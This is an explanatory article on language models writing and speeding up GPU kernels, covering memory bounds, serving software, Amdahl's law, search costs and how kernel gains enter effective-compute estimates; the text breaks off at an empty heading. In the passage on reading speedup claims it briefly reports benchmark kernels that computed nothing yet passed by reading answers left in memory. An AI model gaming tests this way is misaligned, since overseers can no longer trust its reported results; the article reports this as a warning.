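# Automated kernel optimization as a feedback loop in AI development

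## Kernels, serving software and the idea of a feedback loop

Automated kernel optimization is the use of AI systems, in practice large language models, to write and speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's operations on a chip. Since 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have published such gains, some of them in the software that trains and runs their own language models. Faster software lets the same chips do more work, and a developer can use the spare capacity to build a better model, which may then write even faster software. The gain from this feedback loop depends on how chips' time is used, and much of that time goes to something other than arithmetic.

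### GPUs, kernels and the software around them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same simple operation on thousands of pieces of data at once. GPUs were designed to draw images, but they also suit neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 16,896 basic cores, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. Core count alone is a poor guide to speed, because cores must wait for data to reach them.

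Those numbers sit in two kinds of memory. The large kind is outside the processor and holds dozens or hundreds of gigabytes. The small kind is on the processor, next to the cores, and is much faster. An H100 has 256 kilobytes of it for each group of cores, plus 50 megabytes that the whole chip shares, according to Baseten's *GPU Architecture*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributes the difference in speed to the cells of the large memory, which take tens of nanoseconds to respond, while a transistor switches in less than one.

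A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU or another accelerator and carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. It is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. The program loads its inputs from the accelerator's main memory, computes, and writes the result back. A language model runs a long series of kernels for every word it produces.

Most researchers never write a kernel. They build models in PyTorch, a Python framework that offers ready-made operations and picks a kernel for each. For common operations, the kernels come from vendor libraries such as Nvidia's cuBLAS and cuDNN, which Nvidia's engineers have tuned. Someone who writes a kernel directly in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, decides how to divide the work among threads and where to keep the data. Triton, a language whose 1.0 version OpenAI released in 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2021), lets people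 write kernels in a Python-like form and leaves much of the low-level detail to a compiler.

Gaps in vendor libraries are a large part of the case for automation. In its account of KernelEvolve, a system in which a language model writes kernels, Meta calculates how many kernels it needs by multiplying the number of hardware types and generations by the numbers of model architectures and operators. The total runs into the thousands. Many of Meta's operators are too specialised for vendors to support, so they run through slow generic code or fall back to the CPU. A kernel that an engineer has tuned for this year's chip will also underperform on its successor, which is why *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes kernel work as a craft that does not scale.

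### Why the same mathematics can run fast or slow

In *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022), Horace He, an engineer on the PyTorch team, divides a GPU's time into three parts: arithmetic, moving data, and overhead, which is everything else. Overhead comes largely from the software deciding what to do next. In the time Python takes to do one addition, an A100, the GPU generation before the H100, could do 9.75 million operations. Large kernels hide this overhead because the CPU can queue the next kernel while the GPU runs the current one, but a program made of many tiny kernels leaves the GPU waiting.

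Data movement is harder to hide. Suppose a program takes the cosine of every number in a long list, then the cosine of each result. Two separate kernels make four trips to the large memory, to read the list, write the intermediate list, read it back and write the final one. One kernel that does both cosines before writing anything makes only two trips, so it runs about twice as fast. Engineers call this fusion, and He ranks it as the most important optimization in deep learning compilers.

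Tiling handles inputs that are too big for the small memory. The kernel cuts the matrices into blocks that fit and does as much work as it can on each block before fetching another. Data layout also matters, because the large memory delivers data efficiently only in big consecutive chunks. A kernel that reads numbers scattered across it needs many transfers where one would do.

Fusion and tiling can be combined in attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the ones before it. The textbook formula produces a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, normalises it, then multiplies it by another matrix. A naive program stores the whole table in memory between these steps. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) explains how kernels such as FlashAttention avoid this by computing the normalisation as a running total,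 one tile at a time.

Sometimes a kernel can be made faster by simplifying the mathematics. Stanford's *KernelBench*, a set of 250 problems for testing whether language models can write kernels, includes a program that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The obvious code builds the whole diagonal matrix, including the zeros, and runs a full multiplication. Several models instead wrote kernels that scale each row by one number, which gives the same result, and these ran more than 12 times as fast as PyTorch's.

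### The hardware bound and utilization

It is possible to work out in advance how fast a kernel could be. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the textbook that Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, gives the method. A computation needs a certain number of arithmetic operations and has to move a certain number of bytes. Divide each by the chip's rate:

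- arithmetic time = operations ÷ operations per second
- movement time = bytes moved ÷ bytes per second

A chip can usually do both at once, so the computation takes at least as long as the larger of the two. That minimum is the hardware bound. If arithmetic time is the larger, the work is compute-bound, and if movement time is the larger, it is memory-bound. (A program that never overlapped the two would take their sum, which is at most double.)

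Whether a kernel can keep the chip busy depends on how many operations it performs on each byte it moves. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the kernel needs roughly 300 operations per byte. For multiplying large matrices in square tiles, the chapter's formula gives operations per byte as half the tile's side, so tiles of 600 by 600 numbers just reach 300. Tiles of 32 by 32, fetched again from the large memory each time, would give 16 operations per byte and limit the kernel to about a twentieth of the chip's peak speed, even though the multiplications would be the same.

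Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak that a program achieves, and low utilization does not by itself mean the code is bad. For example, a kernel that doubles every number in a list must read four bytes and write four bytes for each 32-bit number. An A100 moves 1.5 trillion bytes a second, so the kernel cannot exceed about 0.19 trillion doublings a second. Horace He measured 0.2 trillion, against a peak of 9.75 trillion for this sort of work. Utilization was only 2%, even though the kernel was already running at the limit set by memory bandwidth. When he changed the kernel to multiply each number repeatedly before writing it back, the running time barely rose until there were 64 multiplications per number.

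So rewriting that kernel on its own gains nothing, and the only way to do better is to change the computation, for instance by fusing the doubling into whatever comes before or after it. The bound is specific to the computation and the chip. How To Scale Your Model puts what an H100 can usually achieve at around 80–85% of its advertised peak, so a matrix multiplication that already runs at 80% has very little room to improve. The "GPU-Util" figure in Nvidia's standard utility measures roughly the share of time in which any kernel at all is running, so the 2% kernel could score 100% on it.

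### Training, inference and the serving stack

Developers run these kernels for training and inference. In training, the model predicts each token in huge batches of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to reduce the errors. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Training needs only throughput, the total number of tokens per second. Inference also needs to be fast for each request because a user is waiting, and this affects the throughput the chips can reach.

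A request goes through two phases. In prefill the model reads the whole prompt in one pass, which gives it many tokens to apply each weight to, and the work is normally compute-bound, like training. Then comes generation, one token at a time, because each token depends on the last. To avoid processing the whole text again at every step, the server stores the intermediate results for each earlier token, called keys and values, in a key-value cache (KV cache). At each step the chip has to load the weights and the cache, and it does very little arithmetic on them. For attention, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* works this out at about one operation per byte, where a chip could do hundreds. Attention during generation is therefore always memory-bound, and for small batches of requests the hardware bound on one step is simple:

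minimum step time = (number of requests × cache per request + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

The chapter applies this to LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. One request with a cache of 8,192 tokens takes at least 5 milliseconds per token, or about 200 tokens a second. Eight such requests together take at least 12 milliseconds per step and yield about 660 tokens a second. Throughput more than triples, but each user waits more than twice as long for each token. No server quite reaches these bounds, but much of inference engineering consists of choosing a point on that trade-off and getting close to it.

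The software that does this is called the serving stack. A request passes through several of its layers before reaching the kernels at the bottom. One of these layers, routing, chooses the machine. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes spreading work across copies of a model by load, by the length of the text, and by whether a machine already holds a useful cache. The cache matters because a chat mostly grows at the end, so a server that has kept the cache from the previous turn needs to process only the new tokens.

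Batching determines which requests are processed together in each step. Early servers ran each batch until its longest answer was complete, leaving the places of finished requests empty. Continuous batching, which the Orca system introduced, lets a new request take a free place after any step. The KV cache also needs managing, because the length of an answer isn't known in advance. Servers once reserved one contiguous stretch of memory for each request, and much of it stayed empty. *LLMRunner* (2026) explains that PagedAttention instead stores the cache in small blocks wherever there is room, and that requests beginning with the same text can share blocks.

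Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. This can raise throughput because checking five tokens takes hardly more memory traffic than producing one. Pan and Li point out that the gain is not guaranteed, since it depends on how often the draft model predicts correctly, which will be more often for common knowledge than for creative writing.

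Improvements in any of these layers can lower the cost of serving a model, so a developer's single overall figure may reflect better routing as much as better kernels.

### How a model optimizes a kernel

Kernel work suits language models partly because software can check and time the results automatically. The procedure is much the same everywhere. A person specifies an operation, a chip and a goal, and supplies a reference version that gives correct results. The model writes a candidate kernel. Software compiles it, runs it on test inputs and compares its output with the reference. If the outputs match, the software times the candidate and calculates the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one. A profiler, which records the chip's activity over time, then shows where the time went, such as waiting for memory or launching too many small kernels. The model reads the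 profiler's report and tries again.

Meta's KernelEvolve adds a search over candidate kernels. It stores the candidates in a tree, has the model refine the promising ones, and sometimes starts afresh when progress stalls. Because no public model has been trained on code for Meta's in-house chips, the system also looks up the relevant hardware manuals and gives them to the model. It may try hundreds of candidates before it reaches the target or uses up its budget.

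Automatically optimized kernels are only as reliable as the tests used to accept them. Stanford's benchmark runs each kernel on five sets of random inputs of fixed shape and accepts outputs within a tolerance of 0.01, a deliberately generous margin that lets models try lower precision or a different algorithm. Meta says KernelEvolve requires outputs to match the reference bit for bit. A loose tolerance lets through kernels that are fast because they are slightly wrong, and any finite set of inputs can miss a rare case. Speed measurements can also mislead, since a speedup over slow reference code may vanish when the kernel is compared with a vendor's library.

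### The feedback loop

The idea that gives automated kernel optimization its wider interest is a chain of four links:

1. A model writes faster code.
2. The faster code raises effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it.
3. The extra compute speeds up AI development.
4. The better model that comes out of this writes still faster code.

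Companies also describe smaller processes as loops. OpenAI calls inference optimization a "continuous feedback loop", meaning that engineers repeatedly measure performance and make changes. Meta describes a "virtuous cycle" in which it trains small models on records of past searches to make them better at writing kernels. Meta's cycle does feed a model's work back into a model, but it does so through training data and could continue without giving researchers any more chip-hours.

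Each of the four links has to be tested separately, because any of them can fail while the others hold. A model may write a kernel that runs ten times as fast as the old one but barely raise effective compute, because the gain is limited by the kernel's share of total running time (Amdahl's law). Effective compute may rise without speeding up AI development if the developer uses the freed chips to serve more customers, or if research is limited by something other than chips. And a better model, even one that is a much better engineer, may have little left to speed up if its predecessor already brought the important kernels close to their hardware bounds.

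## From a faster kernel to a faster system

Developers report gains from faster code as speedups, as percentages of time or cost saved, or as extra output, and the same gain has a different number in each. A gain in one kernel also has to be converted into a gain for the whole system that runs it. Both conversions need only arithmetic, but they change the size of many claimed gains.

### Speedup, time, throughput and cost

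Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so a kernel that took 10 milliseconds and now takes 8 has a speedup of 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25x. It takes 20% less time and can do 25% more work in an hour. If the chip costs the same per hour, each unit of work costs 20% less.

For a speedup of s, then:

- fraction of time saved = 1 − 1/s
- extra throughput = s − 1
- fall in cost per unit of work = 1 − 1/s, at a constant price per chip-hour

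| Speedup | Less time, or lower cost per unit | More output from the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05x | 4.8% | 5% |
| 1.25x | 20% | 25% |
| 1.5x | 33% | 50% |
| 2x | 50% | 100% |
| 10x | 90% | 900% |

Which column a figure comes from hardly matters at 5%, but it matters a great deal at 50%. Cutting cost by 50% doubles the output per dollar, while raising throughput by 50% cuts cost by only a third. The phrase "50% faster" could mean either. Percentages of time saved also can't be added together. Two successive cuts of 20% leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the original time, a total saving of 36% rather than 40%. Speedups are easier to combine, because multiplying 1.25 × 1.25 gives the correct total of 1.56x.

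A speedup figure also depends on whose time it measures. In the earlier example, batching requests to LLaMA 2-13B makes serving much faster for the operator but slower for each user.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes one unit of time. One kernel accounts for a fraction f of it, the kernel's time share, and everything else takes 1 − f. If the kernel becomes s times as fast, its part shrinks to f/s and the rest stays as it was. The new running time is (1 − f) + f/s, so:

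overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967, limits how much a faster kernel can speed up a whole program. If a kernel takes 10% of a program's running time and becomes twice as fast, the new time is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 of the original, and the program runs 1.05x as fast. If the kernel becomes ten times as fast, the program runs 1.10x as fast. Even if the kernel took no time, the other 90% would remain, so the overall speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11x. If several kernels together take 80% of the time and each becomes 1.3x as fast, the new time is 0.2 + 0.8/1.3 = 0.815, and the program runs about 1.23x as fast.

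Each time engineers double the speed of the same kernel, they save less time. After the first doubling, the 10% kernel takes 5% of the original runtime out of a remaining 95%, a share of 5.3%, so a second doubling speeds up the program by only 1.03x. Every part they left alone now takes a larger share of the runtime, and the best target may be a different kernel.

When several kernels are sped up, each saves f × (1 − 1/s) of the original time, and these savings add up. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, start from this sum. Their example is a 1.235x speedup, which saves 0.6% of the total time when the kernel's share is 3%. For a share of 40% they give 9%, but their formula gives 7.6%. Multiplying 40% by the 23.5% gain in the kernel's throughput, instead of by the 19% reduction in its time, would give about 9%.

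They then profiled seven workloads on A100 GPUs to measure each kernel's share of the running time, which benchmarks of single kernels leave out. When a language model with 70 billion weights answered requests, they thought an AI model could plausibly improve kernels that took only 9% of the time, while 86% went to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts had already tuned. The improvable share was about 17% for a 14-billion-weight model and 58% for a recommender system, the kind of model that ranks adverts or posts. They estimated realistic savings of 1.3% to 2.5% of running time for the language models and 8.6% for the recommender.

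Those estimates assume that a model beats the existing kernel in 42% of cases, by a median of 1.55x, the rates measured on recommender kernels. With the lower rates from general kernels (37% and 1.235x), the language models would save only 0.6% to 1.2%. But the calculation also assumes that the tuned matrix kernels can't be improved. If they can, the 80% share in the example above is the relevant one, and a modest speedup would matter a lot. Google reports that its coding agent AlphaEvolve made one matrix kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which suggests that some of these kernels can be improved.

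In training, the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, adds another limit. It took 18% of each training step for the 14-billion-weight model. It has to read and write about 88 billion bytes, which takes about 59 milliseconds at the A100's achievable bandwidth. Agarwal and colleagues measured 56 milliseconds, so rewriting that kernel alone would not help.

Newer model designs can spread the time differently. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. In that training, the kernel that takes the most time computes the gradients for DeepSeek's sparse attention and accounts for 16.86% of all kernel time. Making it twice as fast would speed up the kernels as a whole by 1.09x, and removing it would speed them up by 1.20x. The training run would gain less, because it also spends time outside its kernels.

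### Gains in several layers

A 1.2x speedup from better routing and a 1.25x speedup from better kernels multiply to 1.5x if engineers measure the second speedup on a system that already contains the first. The intermediate running time then cancels out. Multiplying the speedups often gives the wrong total when two teams measure them separately against the same old system.

Speedups from two improvements may not multiply, partly because both can rely on the same idle capacity. Larger batches and speculative decoding, for example, both use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for memory. Each might give a 1.5x speedup alone. But once large batches keep those units busy, checking a draft model's extra tokens adds more time, so the two together give less than 2.25x.

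Speedups may also apply to different parts of the workload. If a developer uses half its chip-hours for serving and half for training, then speeds up serving by 1.2x and training by 1.25x, the same work takes 0.5/1.2 + 0.5/1.25 = 0.817 of the original chip-hours. The overall speedup is 1.22x, not the 1.5x given by multiplying the two.

Google has a way of accounting for this across its TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, express productivity as the product of three fractions:

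- scheduling: the fraction of chip time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once
- runtime: the fraction of that time in which the job makes progress that it also saves
- program: the ideal running time of the computation divided by its actual running time

Each fraction starts where the previous one ends, so multiplying them counts nothing twice. But a change in one can affect another. If a better compiler shortens the accelerator's part of each step, the program fraction rises, but the runtime fraction falls because pauses for loading data now make up more of the job's time. The product rises if the accelerator was the bottleneck. If the bottleneck was the host, the ordinary processors that prepare the data, the product does not change, because the accelerator finishes sooner but waits longer for data.

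Waiting on other chips can have the same effect, and here Amdahl's law may be too optimistic. If each chip computes for 80 milliseconds and exchanges data with other chips for 60 milliseconds at the same time, a training step takes 80 milliseconds. A profiler shows kernels running throughout, so a developer applying Amdahl's law might expect kernels that are twice as fast to halve the step. But computing would then take 40 milliseconds while the exchange still took 60, so the speedup would be only 1.33x. Even faster kernels would not shorten the step further until the network improved.

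Wongpanich and colleagues found that communication also limited many of Google's most expensive workloads. Google deployed a technique that splits the communication into smaller pieces and runs them alongside the computation. It raised throughput by up to 1.38x and brought a language model with 500 billion weights to 72% of peak arithmetic speed on 1,024 chips. By contrast, the scheduling fraction was already above 95% for jobs of every size, so perfect scheduling could add only about 5%. Wongpanich and colleagues also note that a single optimization rarely changes the whole fleet's program fraction much.

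### When a search pays for itself

An automated search costs money for the model's tokens, for the chips that test the candidates, and for the people who check the result. Call the total C. If the new kernel saves a fraction x of the running costs of a workload on which the developer would otherwise spend W, the search pays when:

x × W > C

A search that costs $2,000 and saves 5% of spending pays for itself once spending exceeds $40,000. By Amdahl's law, for example, doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 10% of the running time saves 5%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a saving of 1.3% for the 70-billion-weight model, and at that rate the same search pays for itself only above about $150,000. Only the developer's spending while the kernel is in service counts, and that period may end when the model or the chip changes.

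The cost of the search hardly matters for a large developer's main kernels. On a workload of $100 million, a 5% saving is worth $5 million, enough to pay for a team of engineers. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates that frontier developers put on the order of five engineer-years into optimizing inference for each model architecture. Cheap search matters more for kernels that nobody would have paid an engineer to optimize. METR's own agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, broke even after an average of 27 hours on one H100, while a human specialist often costs thousands of dollars per kernel. METR started from simple PyTorch code, though, so the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to developers who already have tuned kernels.

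The same inequality gives the time share above which optimizing a kernel saves money. Suppose a workload costs $1 million and a better kernel would run 1.25x as fast, cutting that kernel's time by 20%. If an engineer charges $10,000 to write it, the kernel must account for more than 5% of the workload's time. If an automated search costs $100, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Cheaper search therefore makes it worthwhile to optimize rarely used kernels, including many of the thousands of variants that Meta counts across its chips and models.

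Amdahl's law still applies to these small kernels as a group. If the kernels below the old 5% threshold together take 20% of the running time, speeding up each one by 1.25x speeds up the whole workload by only 1.04x. The gain could be larger where a kernel has been running on slow generic code, since 1.25x is then probably too low an estimate.

The inequality also assumes that x is positive. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) tested models optimizing their own solutions to programming problems. In 42 of 44 configurations, the optimized code used more energy on average than the human reference solution, so it never recovered the energy used to optimize it. The other two would break even after about 3.4 million and about 64 million runs per problem. A kernel search can limit its loss to C by keeping the old kernel whenever no candidate beats it, as METR did in its scoring.

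C also depends on more than the price of tokens. *SysLLMatic* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to optimize whole applications. For an application with 400,000 lines of code, the model queries cost at most $5.64. ZXing, with 48,000 lines, took 90 minutes to optimize, and BioJava, with 300,000, took 47. The difference came from the time spent building and testing the code. The time saved by the faster code made up for the optimization time after 416 runs of BioJava and 10,789 runs of ZXing.

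### Reading a speedup claim

Before putting a published speedup into these formulas, a reader needs to know what baseline the developers compared against, what share of the running time the speedup covers, and whose workload they measured it on.

A kernel's measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. In *AutoKernel*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) report a kernel for RMSNorm, a step that rescales numbers inside a language model, that runs 5.29x as fast as PyTorch's ordinary mode but 2.83x as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler. Compiled code isn't always the faster baseline, since their kernel for summing numbers is 2.98x as fast as the compiled version but no faster than ordinary PyTorch. On the largest matrix multiplication they tested, their kernel took more than three times as long as Nvidia's library. The fair comparison is with the fastest code a user could already run, as Agarwal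 and colleagues did.

A baseline is also useless if the new kernel doesn't do the same work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that computed nothing but passed because the test read the correct answer left in memory by the reference program. The lab recommends comparing any result with the shortest time the hardware allows. An H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, so a shorter time means something is wrong.

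A much faster kernel barely speeds up the whole system if the kernel took little of the total run time. In *rl-triton*, Zehnder (2026) wrote a kernel for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The kernel estimates how much better each action turned out than expected. On an H100, it ran about 1,500 to 7,600 times as fast as the simple loop that common libraries use, depending on problem size, and 2.7 to 5.3 times as fast as a version that Zehnder had restructured and compiled. The loop had taken about 2.2% of the time in a complete training update, so replacing it made the update 1.02 times as fast. The compiled version had taken less than 0.1%, and replacing it gave no measurable gain.

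The overall speedup also depends on the workload. When Zehnder trained a much smaller network with four times as many simulated environments, the same loop took 10–15% of the update, and the same kernel sped up the whole update by 1.11x to 1.16x. Agarwal and colleagues measured the shares at one batch size and one input shape per workload, and they point out that the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic shifts with both. A developer that serves longer prompts or larger batches would have to profile its own system to know how much the same kernels would speed it up.

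## Effective compute and how systems efficiency is counted in it

Effective compute is a single scale for comparing the gains from buying more chips, writing faster kernels and finding better training methods, all of which can lead to a more capable model. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI, defines it as the compute of a training run multiplied by an efficiency gain. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the arithmetic, a developer who adopts it and trains on the same chips for the same time has twice the effective compute, because the old method would have needed twice the arithmetic to reach the same result. Epoch AI tracks the inputs to AI, and much of the published work on effective compute comes from its staff or uses its data.

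### Four factors

Researchers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Epoch's definition begins with the FLOP that the chips performed. Kernels matter at an earlier stage, when a developer turns money into FLOP, so a definition that shows their contribution has to begin with the money:

effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × systems efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

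- spending: the dollars that go on chip time
- hardware price-performance: peak operations per dollar
- systems efficiency: useful operations per peak operation
- algorithmic efficiency: the operations that a reference method would need for a given capability, divided by the operations that the current method needs

The units cancel, leaving the number of operations the reference method would have needed. In general, systems efficiency means useful operations per dollar or per chip-hour. Here a separate factor already covers the chip's price and peak speed, so software's contribution is counted as utilization.

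Effective compute should count only useful operations. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to counting compute, distinguishes model FLOPs utilization, which counts the operations that the model's mathematics requires, from hardware FLOPs utilization, which counts every operation the chip executes, including redundant ones. For example, many training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. If engineers find enough memory to avoid this, training gets faster and model FLOPs utilization rises, but hardware FLOPs utilization may barely change because it already counted the repeated operations.

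Many breakdowns of AI progress have no separate category for systems efficiency. *AI accelerating AI progress*, slides from a talk at Anthropic, splits a decade of growth into about 3x a year from more spending, 1.3x from cheaper compute and 2.5x from better algorithms, so a kernel gain has to be counted under one of those three. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* left out utilization because the trend and the sample were both small.

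### What a faster kernel changes

Training an ordinary language model takes roughly 6 × weights × training tokens operations, regardless of how long the training run lasts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills its database of models, explains the 6. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four.

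Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, that takes 4.4 million chip-hours. If better kernels raise utilization to 50%, a 1.25x speedup for the whole system, it takes 3.5 million chip-hours. The FLOP count and the model stay the same. A better training method that reached the same capability with half the tokens would halve the FLOP count and leave utilization unchanged.

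The developer could also keep paying for 4.4 million chip-hours and train a larger model, with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. How a study records either choice depends on what it counts as compute:

| What the study counts | Same model, kernels 1.25x as fast | Same budget, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | No change | 25% more |
| Peak operations (chip time × peak speed) | 20% fewer | No change |
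| Dollars | 20% fewer | No change |

A study that measures algorithmic progress as the fall in compute needed for a given capability will include kernel gains if it counts compute in peak operations or dollars. If it counts operations performed, it will exclude those gains, which will instead appear as growth in compute when developers use the savings for larger runs.

The choice can make a large difference in serving. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x. A count of peak operations would therefore miss a factor of about 1.8. Software probably doesn't account for all of it, because memory limits generation and newer chips also have faster memory.

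### How three estimates count compute

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on standard text-prediction tests, and fitted a formula that predicts each score from the number of weights, the number of training tokens and the date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is close to the roughly nine months that *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found for image models.

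Ho and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × weights × tokens, so their estimate leaves out kernel gains. Their introduction nevertheless lists software frameworks and FlashAttention among algorithmic improvements. FlashAttention gives the same result as the standard attention formula in less time, so it changes none of the quantities they fitted. Any gain from it counts as growth in physical compute instead. They estimate that physical compute has grown about a million-fold since 2014, compared with a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms. Some of the growth in physical compute came from software that kept increasingly large clusters busy.

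Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a single capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. They assume:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a given recipe gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe, meaning its algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a fall of about 6x a year in the compute needed for a given capability. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1x to 50x, largely because they estimated k from only twelve models. Using the models with the best recipes at each date instead gives about 9x.

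This study also counts operations performed, so in principle it leaves kernel gains out. In practice some can slip in, because developers often don't publish the number of operations and it has to be estimated. Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's architecture and data. Where it can't, it multiplies chip time by peak speed and by a utilization rate, which it often has to assume, typically at 30–50% for large runs. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, it multiplied 2,500 days on one V100 GPU by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization of 0.3, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If good kernels had actually raised utilization to 0.375, the run would have performed 1.25 times as many operations as the database shows. The model would then look 1.25 times as efficient in its use of operations as it really was, and the kernel gain would be counted as algorithmic progress.

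This kind of error is small compared with the others. If it arose over a single year, it would turn an estimate of 6x into 7.5x, well inside the range of 1x to 50x. Even the estimates that Epoch labels "Confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction. For some models with no usable details, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores and warns against using those figures to study how scores depend on compute.

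A higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after the first developer reaches it. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before. Compute falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x in the author's weighted average. The paper's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

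Compute is again measured in FLOP, taken from Epoch's database with some manual corrections. This excludes kernel gains in principle, but the method is unusually sensitive to errors because it picks the lowest compute figure at each capability. One underestimate can therefore set the trend, though overestimates rarely matter. An early version gave about 200x, which *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributes to a couple of wrong entries in the database. An outdated utilization rate would also inflate the result.

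Systems efficiency can also enter the estimate through inference. The author scored reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, at their highest effort setting and did not count the compute spent on those steps. Faster serving software helps make long answers affordable, and longer answers raise scores without any more training compute. A commenter objected that training compute is a poor measure of cost for such models. The author replied that for dangerous capabilities the cost of running a model is usually small. That may be true, but it does not show how much of the 16x or 60x comes from better training.

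The post treats any help from existing models, including their research and engineering, as legitimate catch-up progress. Automated kernel work is help of this kind, but the post's method would not count it.

### A worked year, and counting twice

Suppose over one year hardware gives 1.5x as many peak operations per dollar, better kernels and serving software raise systems efficiency by 1.25x, and better methods and data cut the operations needed for a given capability by 3x. At constant spending, effective compute grows by 1.5 × 1.25 × 3, or about 5.6x.

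Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from their logarithms, which add. The systems share is log 1.25 ÷ log 5.625, or about 13%, compared with 23% for hardware and 64% for algorithms. Without the systems gain, the total would have been 4.5x, so faster software contributed about a month and a half of the year's progress. If the developer also tripled its spending, the total would be 17x and the systems share would fall to 8%.

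*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, similarly splits a real fall in training cost into factors. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, whereas OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. The essay suggests that this 600-fold fall might come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software optimization and 8x better data. On those figures, software optimization accounts for 14% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The hardware factor comes from an Epoch estimate that operations per dollar have risen 30% a year, but the other three are the author's guesses.

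The 5.6x total in the example is measured in dollars, so it already includes the hardware and systems gains. Calling it "algorithmic progress" and multiplying it by those gains would give 10.5x, counting them twice. The essay suggests that a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may involve similar double counting. Amodei guessed that "compute multipliers" improve training by perhaps 4x a year, and his examples include running the model more efficiently on the same hardware. He also said that an older estimate of 1.68x a year left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that his own figure includes them. If so, it can't be multiplied by growth in FLOP, which already includes those gains. The essay says that its author has no experience training language models and is unsure what Amodei meant.

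A subtler kind of double counting comes from the choice of baseline. In the essay's example, a developer trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster spends more time on communication, and utilization drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. This is a 1.5x speedup over the 40% baseline. But an estimate of compute growth that assumes 60% utilization throughout already includes that gain, so multiplying the estimate by 1.5 would count the same operations twice.

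Published utilization rates suggest that systems work often offsets the efficiency lost as training runs grow. A reader's comment on the essay lists 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for MegaScale in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Over that time the hardware went from a single GPU to as many as 32,000. A year-on-year comparison would put the systems factor at about 1, even though the engineers may have prevented a large fall. It would be better to judge automated kernel work against the utilization a developer would have had without it, but nobody outside the company can observe that.

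### Cases that are hard to classify

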